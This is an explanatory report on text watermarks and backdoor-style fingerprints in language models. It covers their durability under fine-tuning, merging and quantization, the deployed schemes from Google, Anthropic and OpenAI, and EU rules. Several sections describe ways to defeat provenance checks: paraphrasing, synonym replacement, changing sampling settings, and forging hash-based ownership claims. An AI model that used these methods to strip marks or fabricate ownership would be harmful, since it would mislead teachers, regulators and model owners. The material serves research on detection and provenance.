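Unmarked text would score about 0.05 in the first four rows, so the distilled Kuditipudi scheme had almost no signal left after fine-tuning. With only 100 passages, a rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.1, so small differences in these rows mean little.

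Quantization did little harm to the watermarks in this study, even at 4 bits. Pruning half the weights did little more damage than pruning a fifth, and GaussMark's rate stayed at 0.91 or above.

The bias scheme survived merging best, but mostly because of an artificial assumption. The unmarked model has no output biases, so Gloaguen and colleagues treated its missing biases as at right angles to the watermark. A halfway merge therefore kept 71 percent of the mark instead of half. A user could still remove the biases, so the researchers don't count this watermark as durable on current models.

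Full fine-tuning on ordinary web text did the most damage. After 500 steps, GaussMark's rate was 0.48, the distilled green list's was 0.35 and the bias scheme's was 0.24. LoRA did less damage, leaving rates of 0.52 for the green list and 0.62 for the bias scheme after 2,500 steps.

The subject of the fine-tuning text also mattered. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths problems, the green list's rate on news stories was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after the same amount of training on web text. With LoRA, it stayed at 0.99. But Gloaguen and colleagues found a much larger drop when they tested the models on maths instead of news. Training mainly corrects predictions in the contexts it covers, so a specialised model may lose its watermark first in the kind of text it was built to write.

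They also tried to make the watermark harder for later training to remove. They marked a model, trained the mark away on web text, and noted which weights this training had brought closer to their original values. They then marked a fresh copy by changing only those weights. Its detection rate after a halfway merge was 0.59 instead of 0.50, but it did no better after most other changes, and its perplexity was 9.1 instead of 6.6.

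More watermark training made the signal somewhat more durable. In a small model based on GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues compared distillation on 40 million tokens with distillation on 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate was 0.47 with the shorter distillation and 0.63 with the longer one. After as many steps on maths problems, the rates were 0.48 and 0.81. A model that learned from the watermarked teacher from the start of its training, also on 9 billion tokens, kept a rate of 0.91 after the maths but only 0.57 after the web text. This suggests that a publisher could make the mark more durable by including it in the original training, although that would be expensive to test on a large model.

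### Later methods after fine-tuning

Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenStamp models on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. They used LoRA and applied it to the output layer too, which holds the watermark. Detection fell steadily for OpenStamp, GaussMark, the bias scheme and a distilled green list, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Bakshi and colleagues describe this training as an attempt to remove the mark, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues treat almost the same training as ordinary use.

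Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The rates below are for Llama-2-7B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Watermark | News stories after instruction tuning | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| Bias scheme | 0.965 | 0.707 |
| GaussMark | 0.775 | 0.301 |
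| Distilled green list | 0.952 | 0.090 |

LoRA changed only the inner layers this time and left the watermarked output layer alone, which makes OpenStamp's perfect score on news less impressive. The bias scheme had the same advantage, so its lower score on answers may come partly from the answers being more predictable than news stories. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's rate was 0.998 on news and 0.454 on answers.

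MarkTune's signal also weakened under LoRA fine-tuning, but no faster than that of GaussMark or a distilled green list. Because it started out stronger, Zhao, Wu and Block could still detect it in a substantial share of passages after 1,500 steps.

The MarkTune paper tests full fine-tuning on a GaussMark model with unusually strong noise, but not on a finished MarkTune model. The GaussMark model's detection rate at 1 percent false positives fell from 0.970 to 0.888 after 200 steps and 0.726 after 1,000. Its perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37 as the training repaired the damage the noise had done to its predictions. The watermark faded much more slowly than in Gloaguen and colleagues' test of GaussMark, probably because the model, noise and training settings were different.

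MarkTune's rate fell surprisingly far after 8-bit quantization, from 0.964 to 0.754. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, the same kind of quantization reduced GaussMark's rate on Llama-2-7B only from 0.846 to 0.842. MarkTune may store its signal in finer detail, or Qwen3-4B may be more sensitive to rounding. Testing GaussMark on a quantized Qwen3-4B would help distinguish these explanations. After merging, MarkTune's rate was 0.584, higher than the roughly 0.40 predicted by the halving arithmetic.

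### A watermark trained to survive merging

In July 2026, Scharff and colleagues introduced merge-adversarial training, which simulates merging while the model learns the watermark. As in ordinary distillation, the student $\theta$ starts as a copy of the unmarked model $\theta_0$. At each step, the training code picks a random share $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and builds a temporary merged model:

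$$\theta_M=\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta_0 .$$

It then measures how far the merged model's probabilities are from those of the watermarked teacher, $q$, and adjusts the student to reduce

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha}\sum_t D_{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_M}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

If the teacher's odds in the weather example are 88–12, the student's weights must give roughly those odds even when three quarters of the merged model comes from the unmarked original.

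No offset could do this perfectly if its effect on the logits were proportional to its size. An offset strong enough at a share of 0.25 would be four times too strong without merging. A rough least-squares calculation puts the best compromise at about 1.5 times the normal strength. But the trained green-list models don't look like models with a much stronger mark. Before merging, the detector caught 98.0 percent of their English passages, compared with 98.7 percent for ordinary distillation. Their perplexity was slightly higher in English (5.69 instead of 5.39) and slightly lower in German and French. The training seems to have produced changes whose effect levels off, so that half the offset gives nearly the full signal. In the last row of the large table, merging didn't reduce detection at all, which supports this explanation.

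Varying the share $\alpha$ during training was important. On a 1-billion-parameter model, fixing it at 0.3 worsened detection after every merge the researchers tried, including one at 0.3, and raised perplexity from 6.25 to 9.35.

Scharff and colleagues trained only against linear merging (straight averaging), but tested SLERP and TIES merging as well. TIES, as they used it, takes the differences between two models, discards the smaller half, rescales the rest and adds a chosen share of them to one of the models.

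In the most realistic test, they fine-tuned one copy of the watermarked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on German and another on maths, then merged the two. The table gives the percentage of passages detected after an equal merge, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Each cell shows ordinary distillation first and merge-adversarial training second.

| Merging algorithm | English | German | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
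| Linear | 32.6, 46.6 | 26.0, 72.5 | 5.0, 42.1 |
| SLERP | 34.8, 47.0 | 21.6, 70.4 | 8.3, 53.0 |
| TIES | 30.2, 49.4 | 53.6, 78.0 | 10.7, 32.9 |

The new method has the higher detection rate in every case, but most of the rates are still low. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop, before the merge. The German specialist's detection rate on English text fell from 98.7 to 35.4 percent with ordinary distillation and from 98.0 to 33.8 percent with the new method, so training against merging gave no protection against fine-tuning.

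With the new method, merging actually restored some of the signal. On German text, the detection rate was 17.1 percent for the German specialist and 39.8 percent for the maths specialist, but 72.5 percent for their linear merge. Both specialists started from the same marked weights, so if fine-tuning added $f_1$ to one and $f_2$ to the other, their average is

$$\theta_0+\Delta+\tfrac12(f_1+f_2).$$

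The watermark's offset stays whole, while the changes from each round of fine-tuning are halved. The ordinary watermark did not clearly recover under linear or SLERP merging, perhaps because it needs more of its offset intact.

Merging a watermarked model with the unmarked model usually weakens detection more than merging watermarked descendants does. Scharff and colleagues compared the merge with the unmarked model to more complicated merges of descendants that contained the same share of the marked model. With SLERP, detection was lower after the merge with the unmarked model in 93 percent of the cases they tested, but this pattern didn't hold for TIES. A publisher who keeps the original weights secret would rarely face merges with the unmarked model, because all the models that users merge would normally descend from the marked release.

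The method also worked on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, but less well. After an equal SLERP merge with the unmarked version, it raised detection from 27.4 to 44.8 percent. When the marked model made up only 30 percent of the merge, it raised detection from 9.0 to 13.8 percent. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 48 processor-hours, three times as long as ordinary distillation but still little for a company that can train such a model.

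### Deliberate removal

An attacker can also remove the mark by rewriting the finished text, as the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes. Bakshi and colleagues found that after another language model paraphrased the text, OpenStamp's detection rate at 1 percent false positives fell to 0.907 on Llama-2-7B and 0.791 on Mistral-7B. GaussMark's fell to 0.550 and 0.409 on the same models. OpenStamp does better partly because it gives similar passages similar green lists. Without that feature, its rate on Llama-2-7B was 0.762.

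For MarkTune on Qwen3-4B, the rate was 0.852 after light paraphrasing and 0.254 after heavy paraphrasing, compared with 0.074 for the SynthID wrapper after heavy paraphrasing. MarkTune's detector adds up evidence from the whole text and doesn't depend on short runs of words staying intact, but heavy paraphrasing still removed most of the signal.

Attacks on the weights have had mixed results. Bakshi and colleagues tried to replace OpenStamp's marked output layer with a newly trained one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model was useless, with a perplexity of 352, up from 15.1 before the attack. An attacker with more data and computing power might do better.

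A watermark can survive in a model trained to imitate the marked one. Zhao, Wu and Block trained an unmarked Llama-2-7B to imitate the probabilities of a version marked with MarkTune. The copy's detection rate was 0.916, compared with 0.982 for the marked model. They didn't test a smaller copy or one with a different architecture. They also note that no in-weights watermark is known to withstand an adversary who retrains a model from scratch on the marked output.

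### Changes that remain untested

Gloaguen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because users of open models did it much less often than ordinary fine-tuning. This is the most important omission, since developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason and to follow human preferences. It doesn't push the model towards the word frequencies of a fixed collection of text, so it might leave a watermark intact. But it could also make answers more predictable, which would leave less room for the signal.

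Neither OpenStamp nor the finished MarkTune model has a published result for full fine-tuning, the change that did the most damage in the durability study. The pruning tests covered only methods that remove individual weights, not those that remove whole rows or layers and then retrain the model. Scharff and colleagues tested up to three rounds of merging, but a popular model may go through more. There is also little evidence about changes made in sequence, such as fine-tuning a model, merging it and then storing it at 4 bits. The signal might still be detectable after any one of these steps, but the losses could add up.

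## Experiments on marks revealed by secret inputs

A publisher who only wants to recognise copies of a model doesn't have to mark all of the model's output. A secret-trigger mark, which is a backdoor the publisher plants in its own model, is enough. The publisher later tries the secret inputs, called triggers, on any product that might be a copy.

### Abstract pictures with wrong labels

Several groups planted marks of this kind in image classifiers in 2018. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) also gave owners a cryptographic way to prove that they had chosen the secret inputs in advance.

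The researchers collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random class label, such as "automobile". They trained a network on ordinary photographs and added two of these trigger pictures to every batch of 100. The table compares networks trained this way with unmarked ones. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
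|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 percent | 93.8 percent | 7 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 percent | 73.7 percent | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ImageNet | 66.6 percent | 66.5 percent | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The networks had room to memorise 100 odd pictures without getting noticeably worse at their real task.

### How many matches are enough

The unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7 triggers, close to the 10 expected by chance. Because the trigger labels were drawn at random from ten classes, an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each one, no matter how it classifies abstract pictures.

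Suppose the owner has 20 triggers. An unrelated model would match two on average, and the chance that it matches at least ten is

$$\Pr[X\ge 10]=\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k}\approx 7.2\times10^{-6},$$

or about 1 in 140,000. Five matches would be weak evidence, because an unrelated model gets at least five about 4 percent of the time. The number of suspects matters too. An owner who tested 10,000 unrelated models would have about a 7 percent chance of finding one with ten or more matches.

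### Proving that the triggers came first

These odds don't apply if the accuser picked the triggers after seeing the suspect's model. Anyone can get 20 matches out of 20 by showing a classifier 20 strange pictures, writing down its answers and presenting them as a secret planted long ago.

Adi and colleagues prevent this with commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the owner fixes a secret now and reveals it later. A simple version uses a cryptographic hash function $H$. For a trigger $x$, the owner picks a random string $r$ and publishes

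$$c=H(x\,\|\,r)$$

on a public record that shows the date. The symbol $\|$ means joining the two together. Nobody can work out the trigger from $c$, and the random string stops people from testing guesses. In a dispute, the owner reveals $x$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash. The owner can't switch to a different trigger, because finding another input with the same hash is infeasible.

In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner commits to each picture and each label separately. A judge then checks that the labels are wrong, that the commitments open correctly, and that the suspect's model gives nearly all the committed labels.

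Opening a commitment reveals the trigger, and anyone who learns it can retrain the model to answer it normally. This is not a problem if the judge is honest and keeps the triggers private. Otherwise, the owner can reveal a new batch in each dispute until none are left. In principle, the owner could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the judge that the model matches the committed triggers without revealing the ones still in use. Adi and colleagues sketched such a proof but left a practical version as an open problem.

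### What survived retraining

The security theorem assumes that the triggers are hard to remove, in the sense that anyone who could remove them in a given time could also train an equally accurate model from scratch in that time. Only experiments can show whether real networks behave this way.

Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked CIFAR networks for as long as the original training had taken. Networks that had seen the triggers from the start of training still classified nearly all of them as intended, but those that had learned the triggers afterwards lost many when the researchers reset the output layer and retrained the whole network. The small language models in the durability study showed a similar pattern after fine-tuning on maths.

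Adapting a network to a new task did more damage. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on another photo collection matched 72 triggers, and an ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 matched 24. Even 24 is far beyond chance, because an unrelated model choosing among 1,000 classes would match 0.1 on average. But that score would fail the judge's formal test, which requires nearly all the triggers to match. The researchers also had to restore the original output layer before testing, because the new task had different classes. An owner who can only send queries to a suspect's product couldn't restore the layer.

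### Ten keys and a hedgehog

For language models, researchers usually call these marks fingerprints. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to answer ten secret keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. The training set had at most 60 examples, most of them ordinary instructions that kept the model answering other inputs normally. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one processor.

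Researchers marked 11 models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions and conversations. One version of the method kept all ten fingerprints in every case with little loss of performance, but checking for them requires access to part of the suspect model's weights. The version that needs only queries kept between 32 and 44 percent of its fingerprints on ten of the models, and it hurt their performance.

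Xu and colleagues improved the query-only version by putting each key inside a normal-looking conversation and training the model only on the response. All the fingerprints then survived fine-tuning in 11 of 12 tests on four models, and 75 percent survived in the other test. The keys are still conspicuous gibberish, so a company running a stolen copy could refuse to answer them.

### Chain & Hash

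Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, also use ten questions, which can be random tokens or unusual but natural English. The owner doesn't choose the answers freely. A hash of the question $q_i$, the full set of questions $Q$ and a list $R$ of 256 short phrases selects one phrase from the list:

$$j=H(q_i\,\|\,Q\,\|\,R)\bmod 256.$$

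The owner trains the model to begin its answer to each of ten questions with a selected phrase, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt", and claims ownership of a suspect model if at least two of its ten answers match. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a 0.001 probability of matching on each question, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,000.

The experiments covered four models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but when the secret inputs were natural questions, Llama-3-8B lost 6 percent of its score on school maths and Phi-3-Mini lost 3 percent. Storing the weights at 8 bits had almost no effect on the fingerprints.

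After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on medical conversations, its owner needed between 1 and 25 rounds of all ten questions to have a 99 percent chance of two matches. For the base model after instruction tuning, the owner needed 270 rounds in the worst case. Repeating the questions also gives unrelated models more chances to match. With the assumed probability of 0.001, an unrelated model would pass about 2.4 percent of the time over 25 rounds and 72 percent of the time over 270. That probability is deliberately high, and the measured one was far lower for some models, but an owner who allows many rounds needs a stricter rule than two matches.

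A system prompt can also make a fingerprint fail without any change to the weights. This is a standing instruction, such as "always answer like a pirate", that a company adds for the model to read before each question. Russinovich and colleagues train the model with many such prompts so that the fingerprint overrides them. When they tested the hedgehog method with an instruction to be courteous, the probability of the expected response fell below 4 percent.

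### Thousands of fingerprints

If every use exposes a fingerprint, a set of ten soon runs out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its benchmark scores.

The secret inputs, or keys, are ordinary English, and each response is a sensible but uncommon next token. The method ranks the possible tokens by probability, sets aside the most likely ones until they total at least 80 percent, and picks at random from the next three. In the four-word weather example, "grey" and "overcast" total 84 percent, so "windy" is the first word the method could pick. Teaching a model to write "windy" there disturbs it much less than teaching it a random word.

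When Nasery and colleagues embedded 1,024 fingerprints in a model, 77 percent survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, the instruction dataset used in several of the durability tests. Only 9 percent survived when the fingerprint responses were random words. With 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60 percent survived. Dropping the steps that hold the model close to its original weights and behavior would have kept 97 percent of the 1,024, but would have lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

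The owner chooses each fingerprint's token at random from three, so an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it, averaged over the owner's choices. This limit is weak for a single fingerprint, but Nasery and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of matching more than half of 1,024 fingerprints below $10^{-24}$.

A fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning can still fail under attack. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on ten recent fingerprinting schemes. The attacks completely defeated the ownership check in all ten, while the models stayed useful.

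### Ordinary questions as triggers

Recent methods try to avoid suspicious questions and fixed answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a model to organise its conclusions in secret patterns whenever it answers questions in one field, such as mathematics or medicine. The wording can vary as long as the relations between the ideas stay the same. The owner asks 100 ordinary questions from that field and claims the model if more than 22 conclusions fit the patterns. Sun and colleagues put the rate of accidental fits for unmarked models at no more than about 3 percent.

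The method identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, including fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. It also identified a model trained to imitate a marked one, even when only 5 percent of the training examples came from the chosen field. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a related method that spreads an owner's signature over the answers to many natural questions. These methods come closer to marking everyday output, but they still require many answers from the same model.

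### What a match identifies

The owner must send inputs to a suspected copy to check it for a secret-trigger mark, so a copy on someone's private computer will usually go undetected.

The mark also can't trace a text of unknown origin to the model, because ordinary answers are unlikely to show much sign of it. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, penalise any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

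A match also doesn't show who leaked the model unless each customer's copy has different fingerprints. Customers could then compare their copies and refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each fingerprint to about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random. With 2,048 fingerprints in total, any three copies share about 29. In simulations with 2,048 customers, this was enough to identify at least one of three colluding customers almost every time.

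### False claims

Commitments stop an accuser from inventing triggers after seeing a model, but an accuser can also cheat beforehand. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed how in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, using adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such pictures often fool other classifiers trained for the same task.

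A false accuser trains a model on similar data, alters some pictures until that model mislabels them, and publishes a dated commitment to them. When another company later trains its own model independently, the pictures fool it too. The accuser then reveals the committed pictures and claims theft. Liu and colleagues succeeded with false claims against all five types of ownership test they tried, including Adi and colleagues' test, and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

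The one-in-ten calculation fails here because the accuser didn't label the pictures at random. A judge could require accusers to commit to the pictures first and then take the labels from a public source of random numbers, so that they couldn't tailor the pictures to the labels.

Chain & Hash uses a hash to assign answers for a similar reason, and Russinovich and colleagues call forgery computationally infeasible without fine-tuning the model. But their rule requires only two of the ten answers to match, which is far easier than matching all ten by luck, which would take about $10^{24}$ attempts. A forger could write ten questions that almost any chatbot would answer with "Sure", then keep adding meaningless characters to one of them. Each change reassigns all ten answers, and after about 1,500 attempts on average, the hash would assign "Sure" to at least two questions. A computer could do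 this in well under a second, and the forger could publish a commitment to the questions before the victim's model existed.

Both tricks produce triggers that work on models unrelated to the accuser's. A judge can therefore expose the tricks by trying the triggers on several independent models before considering the suspect's model. This is easy with chatbots, but for a specialised image classifier the judge might have to train the independent models first.

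## What deployed watermarks show

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI want a watermark that can identify a single passage of text, rather than a secret trigger that can identify a copied model. All three run their wrappers on their own servers, where users can't replace the sampler, as the proofs about wrappers assume.

### The Gemini trial

*Watermarking text in LLM outputs*, a page on the LifeArchitect website, quotes Google's claim that SynthID-Text in Gemini was, to the company's knowledge, the first large-scale deployment of a watermark for generated text. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported a live trial covering about 20 million Gemini responses.

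Google sent part of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates with those of the unmarked model. According to Anthropic, which cites the trial in support of its own watermark, the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, human raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

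A trial of this size can detect very small effects. If Google had split the responses evenly and users had given 1 percent of them a thumbs-up, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.0045 percentage points. Even a change from 1.00 to 1.01 percent would then be statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that Gemini's users didn't find individual marked answers worse.

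The ratings are weaker evidence about variety, because people rate one answer at a time. Twenty users could each like the same story idea without knowing that the other nineteen had received it. The ratings also don't measure detection, including how many marked passages a detector would still recognise after users had edited them and pasted them into essays or emails.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark appears in Claude's own apps, in the developer API, and in the versions of Claude offered through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A European law prompted the change, but Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

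Anthropic's watermark for Claude is a wrapper in the sense Aaronson described, not a mark in the weights. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that watermarking happens "at the model level", by which Anthropic means that the watermark appears whichever product the text comes from. The company's technical explanation says that only the source of randomness changes, and InfoQ (2026) likewise reports that the watermark works purely at the sampling layer.

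Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random place. The rolls look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the game. The comparison leaves out that a simple wrapper always gets the same numbers from the same key and the same few preceding words, whereas each new game can start at a new place in pi. Unless Anthropic has added protection against these repeats, Claude's answers to similar prompts could become less varied. The company says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its explanation includes no figures.

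The explanation also gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Anthropic's only statements about editing are that light changes probably won't remove the mark completely and that replacing every word will.

Whether a text carries a detectable watermark depends on how many of its words Claude chose. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation is watermarked even though the ideas are the student's. If the student writes in English and asks Claude to correct only the grammar, nearly all the words remain the student's, and Claude's few corrections may contain too little of the watermark to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could put an AI signature on releases that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up. That risk is real for translation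 or heavy rewriting but small for proofreading.

### When developers change the sampling settings

On November 16, Anthropic extended the watermark to four older models: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The news site The Decoder reported that the watermark applies to these models only when developers keep the default sampling settings, according to *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in New University, the student newspaper of the University of California, Irvine.

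Anthropic says only that the output of these older models "may not reliably carry the text watermark" when a developer changes any of three settings. The warning also covers Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.6, but not the other 13 models on Anthropic's list as of early December, so the report doesn't apply to Claude as a whole.

The three settings are temperature, top_k and top_p. Top_k restricts the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. According to Google's developer page for SynthID, the watermark acts after top_k and top_p have removed the other candidates. If a developer sets top_k to 1, only one candidate is left, so the key cannot affect the choice.

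A lower temperature has a similar but less drastic effect. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds in favor of the likelier token from 9:1 to 81:1, which gives it a probability of about 0.988. The formula for SynthID's tournament then gives a signal of 0.006 from a single round, down from 0.045. A detector would need more than 50 times as much text made up of such choices to reach the same confidence.

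Lost entropy can't be the whole explanation. Raising the temperature makes the model's choices more random, which should help the watermark, yet Anthropic's warning covers every non-default value. The older models may handle custom settings in a part of the software that the wrapper doesn't fully cover. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the newer models have no such warning. Their wrapper may work better with custom settings, or developers may not be able to change those settings.

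Whatever the cause, these developers can weaken the mark without Claude's weights or key because they control part of how the server picks tokens. Anthropic could respond by changing its software or refusing some settings. A company that has published its weights can't do either, because the sampler runs on someone else's computer. Temperature also affects a mark in the weights differently. Lowering it strengthened the signal in the student models that Gu and colleagues trained.

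### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI had a prototype of Aaronson's scheme in 2022 but didn't announce a text watermark until October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Its earlier fear of losing customers had some basis. Willison (2024) quotes a report on an April 2023 survey in which nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. That concern is weaker only in places where a law also binds OpenAI's rivals.

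Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, only for users in the European Union. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. A business that wants to hide the model's role can therefore leave it off.

The method, textGrain, uses a secret key to influence which tokens the model picks. *TextSeal2* (2026) lists nine authors for the technical report in its references. They include Xiang Li and Weijie Su, who also worked on the *Annals of Statistics* study that found better detection rules for earlier watermarks.

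According to Li, the main difference from other schemes is that developers can decide how much of the model's entropy the watermark uses. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais compares entropy to money that a developer can budget. Aaronson's rule uses all of the entropy, so it can give a repeated prompt the same answer each time. Using less leaves more variety between answers but gives the detector less evidence.

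OpenAI published more about detection than Anthropic did. The table shows OpenAI's results on answers to questions from ELI5, a collection drawn from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the psychology tests, the detector had a target false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Text | Length | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology answers, unedited | 200 tokens | About 80 percent |
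| Psychology answers, unedited | 400 tokens | About 95 percent |
| English passages in the editing test, unedited | 400 tokens | About 92 percent |
| The same, with 10 percent of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 66 percent |
| The same, with 25 percent of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 17 percent |

Detection was much lower for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its choice of words. Even for psychology, doubling the length of the text raised the detection rate from 80 percent to only 95 percent, when it would have reached about 98 percent if all passages had the same entropy. Some answers probably have much lower entropy than others, and extra length does little to make the watermark in those answers easier to detect.

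Li explains that a few synonym substitutions can do so much damage because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, so changing one word can disturb the signal at several positions. If each token's score depends on that token and the two before it, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 73 percent of these three-token runs intact, and replacing a quarter leaves 42 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a detector that caught 92 percent of watermarked texts before the edits would catch about 65 percent after a tenth of the tokens were replaced and 23 percent after a quarter were. OpenAI's actual setting may differ, but these rough estimates are close to its measurements.

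Someone who wanted to evade detection could have another chatbot replace a quarter of the words with synonyms in seconds, which takes less effort than the attack of Zhang and colleagues. But OpenAI's test doesn't show how good the text was after the changes, and careless synonyms can make an essay noticeably worse.

The same figures show why a positive result needs careful interpretation. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, of which 100 came from a watermarked model. If nobody has edited them, the detector flags about 92 of the marked passages and 9 of the other 900, so about one flagged passage in 11 is unmarked. If the students who used the model have replaced a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 17 marked passages and still flags 9 unmarked ones, so more than a third of the resulting accusations would be false.

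Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* includes a more optimistic claim about short texts, that 20 words can be enough in theory. In the article, the researcher John Thickstun says that, with certain combinations of words, a text as short as a tweet could have a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a short passage can contain many open choices and happen to score very highly, even though a typical passage of that length won't.

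OpenAI says that the watermark made little or no difference to its benchmark scores. It also says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. These are all the company's own results, but Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let other researchers repeat the comparison.

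### What European law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced their watermarks to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* explains that the marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as the technology allows.

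The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Anthropic added its four older models about two weeks before that deadline. OpenAI activated its watermark in ChatGPT in November, according to a report in *Le Monde* that Clubic cites. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

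"As the technology allows" is a flexible standard, and Desmarais notes that there is no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so nobody yet knows whether textGrain meets it. A regulator could reasonably accept an 80 percent detection rate on 200-token passages if no other method did better. It would be harder to call textGrain robust, because replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms removes most of the signal, but other text watermarks that depend on short runs of words have the same weakness.

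The European Commission published a Code of Practice on June 10, 2026, to help companies comply. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes it as a voluntary set of measures in two sections. One covers marking by providers of generative AI systems, and the other covers visible labels from those who use AI tools to publish deepfakes or articles on matters of public interest. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta.

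According to Search Engine Journal, the Code doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This makes sense statistically, since watermarks in short passages are hard to detect without many false alarms. But most product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so the exemption covers much of the mass-produced propaganda that first interested Aaronson in watermarking.

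### Open-weight models

The duty in Article 50(2) falls on companies that provide AI systems, and a set of published weights isn't a finished product. A European company that builds a customer-service chatbot on a downloaded model runs the server itself, so it can mark the chatbot's answers with SynthID's open-source code, or with textGrain once OpenAI releases it, even if the model's publisher put nothing in the weights. Someone who runs the same model on a laptop to write essays has no reason to mark the output.

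Signatories can sign the Code in more than one role. Anthropic, for example, signed as a provider of both generative AI models and generative AI systems. The distinction matters much more to open-weight publishers than to companies that keep their weights private. A company with private weights can mark text on its own servers in either role, but any marking that must still work after a model is downloaded has to be in the weights.

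There is little sign that large publishers build text watermarks into the weights of their open models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* compared seven leading developers and found no text watermark of any kind at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI or Anthropic. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI all publish open-weight models. The survey predates the European rules, so it doesn't rule out a mark in a newer release. A publisher could also have added a mark without announcing it, but that wouldn't help a reader or a university check a text. The clearest public examples of in-weights text watermarks are still research demonstrations, such as the four marked models that Bakshi and colleagues released.

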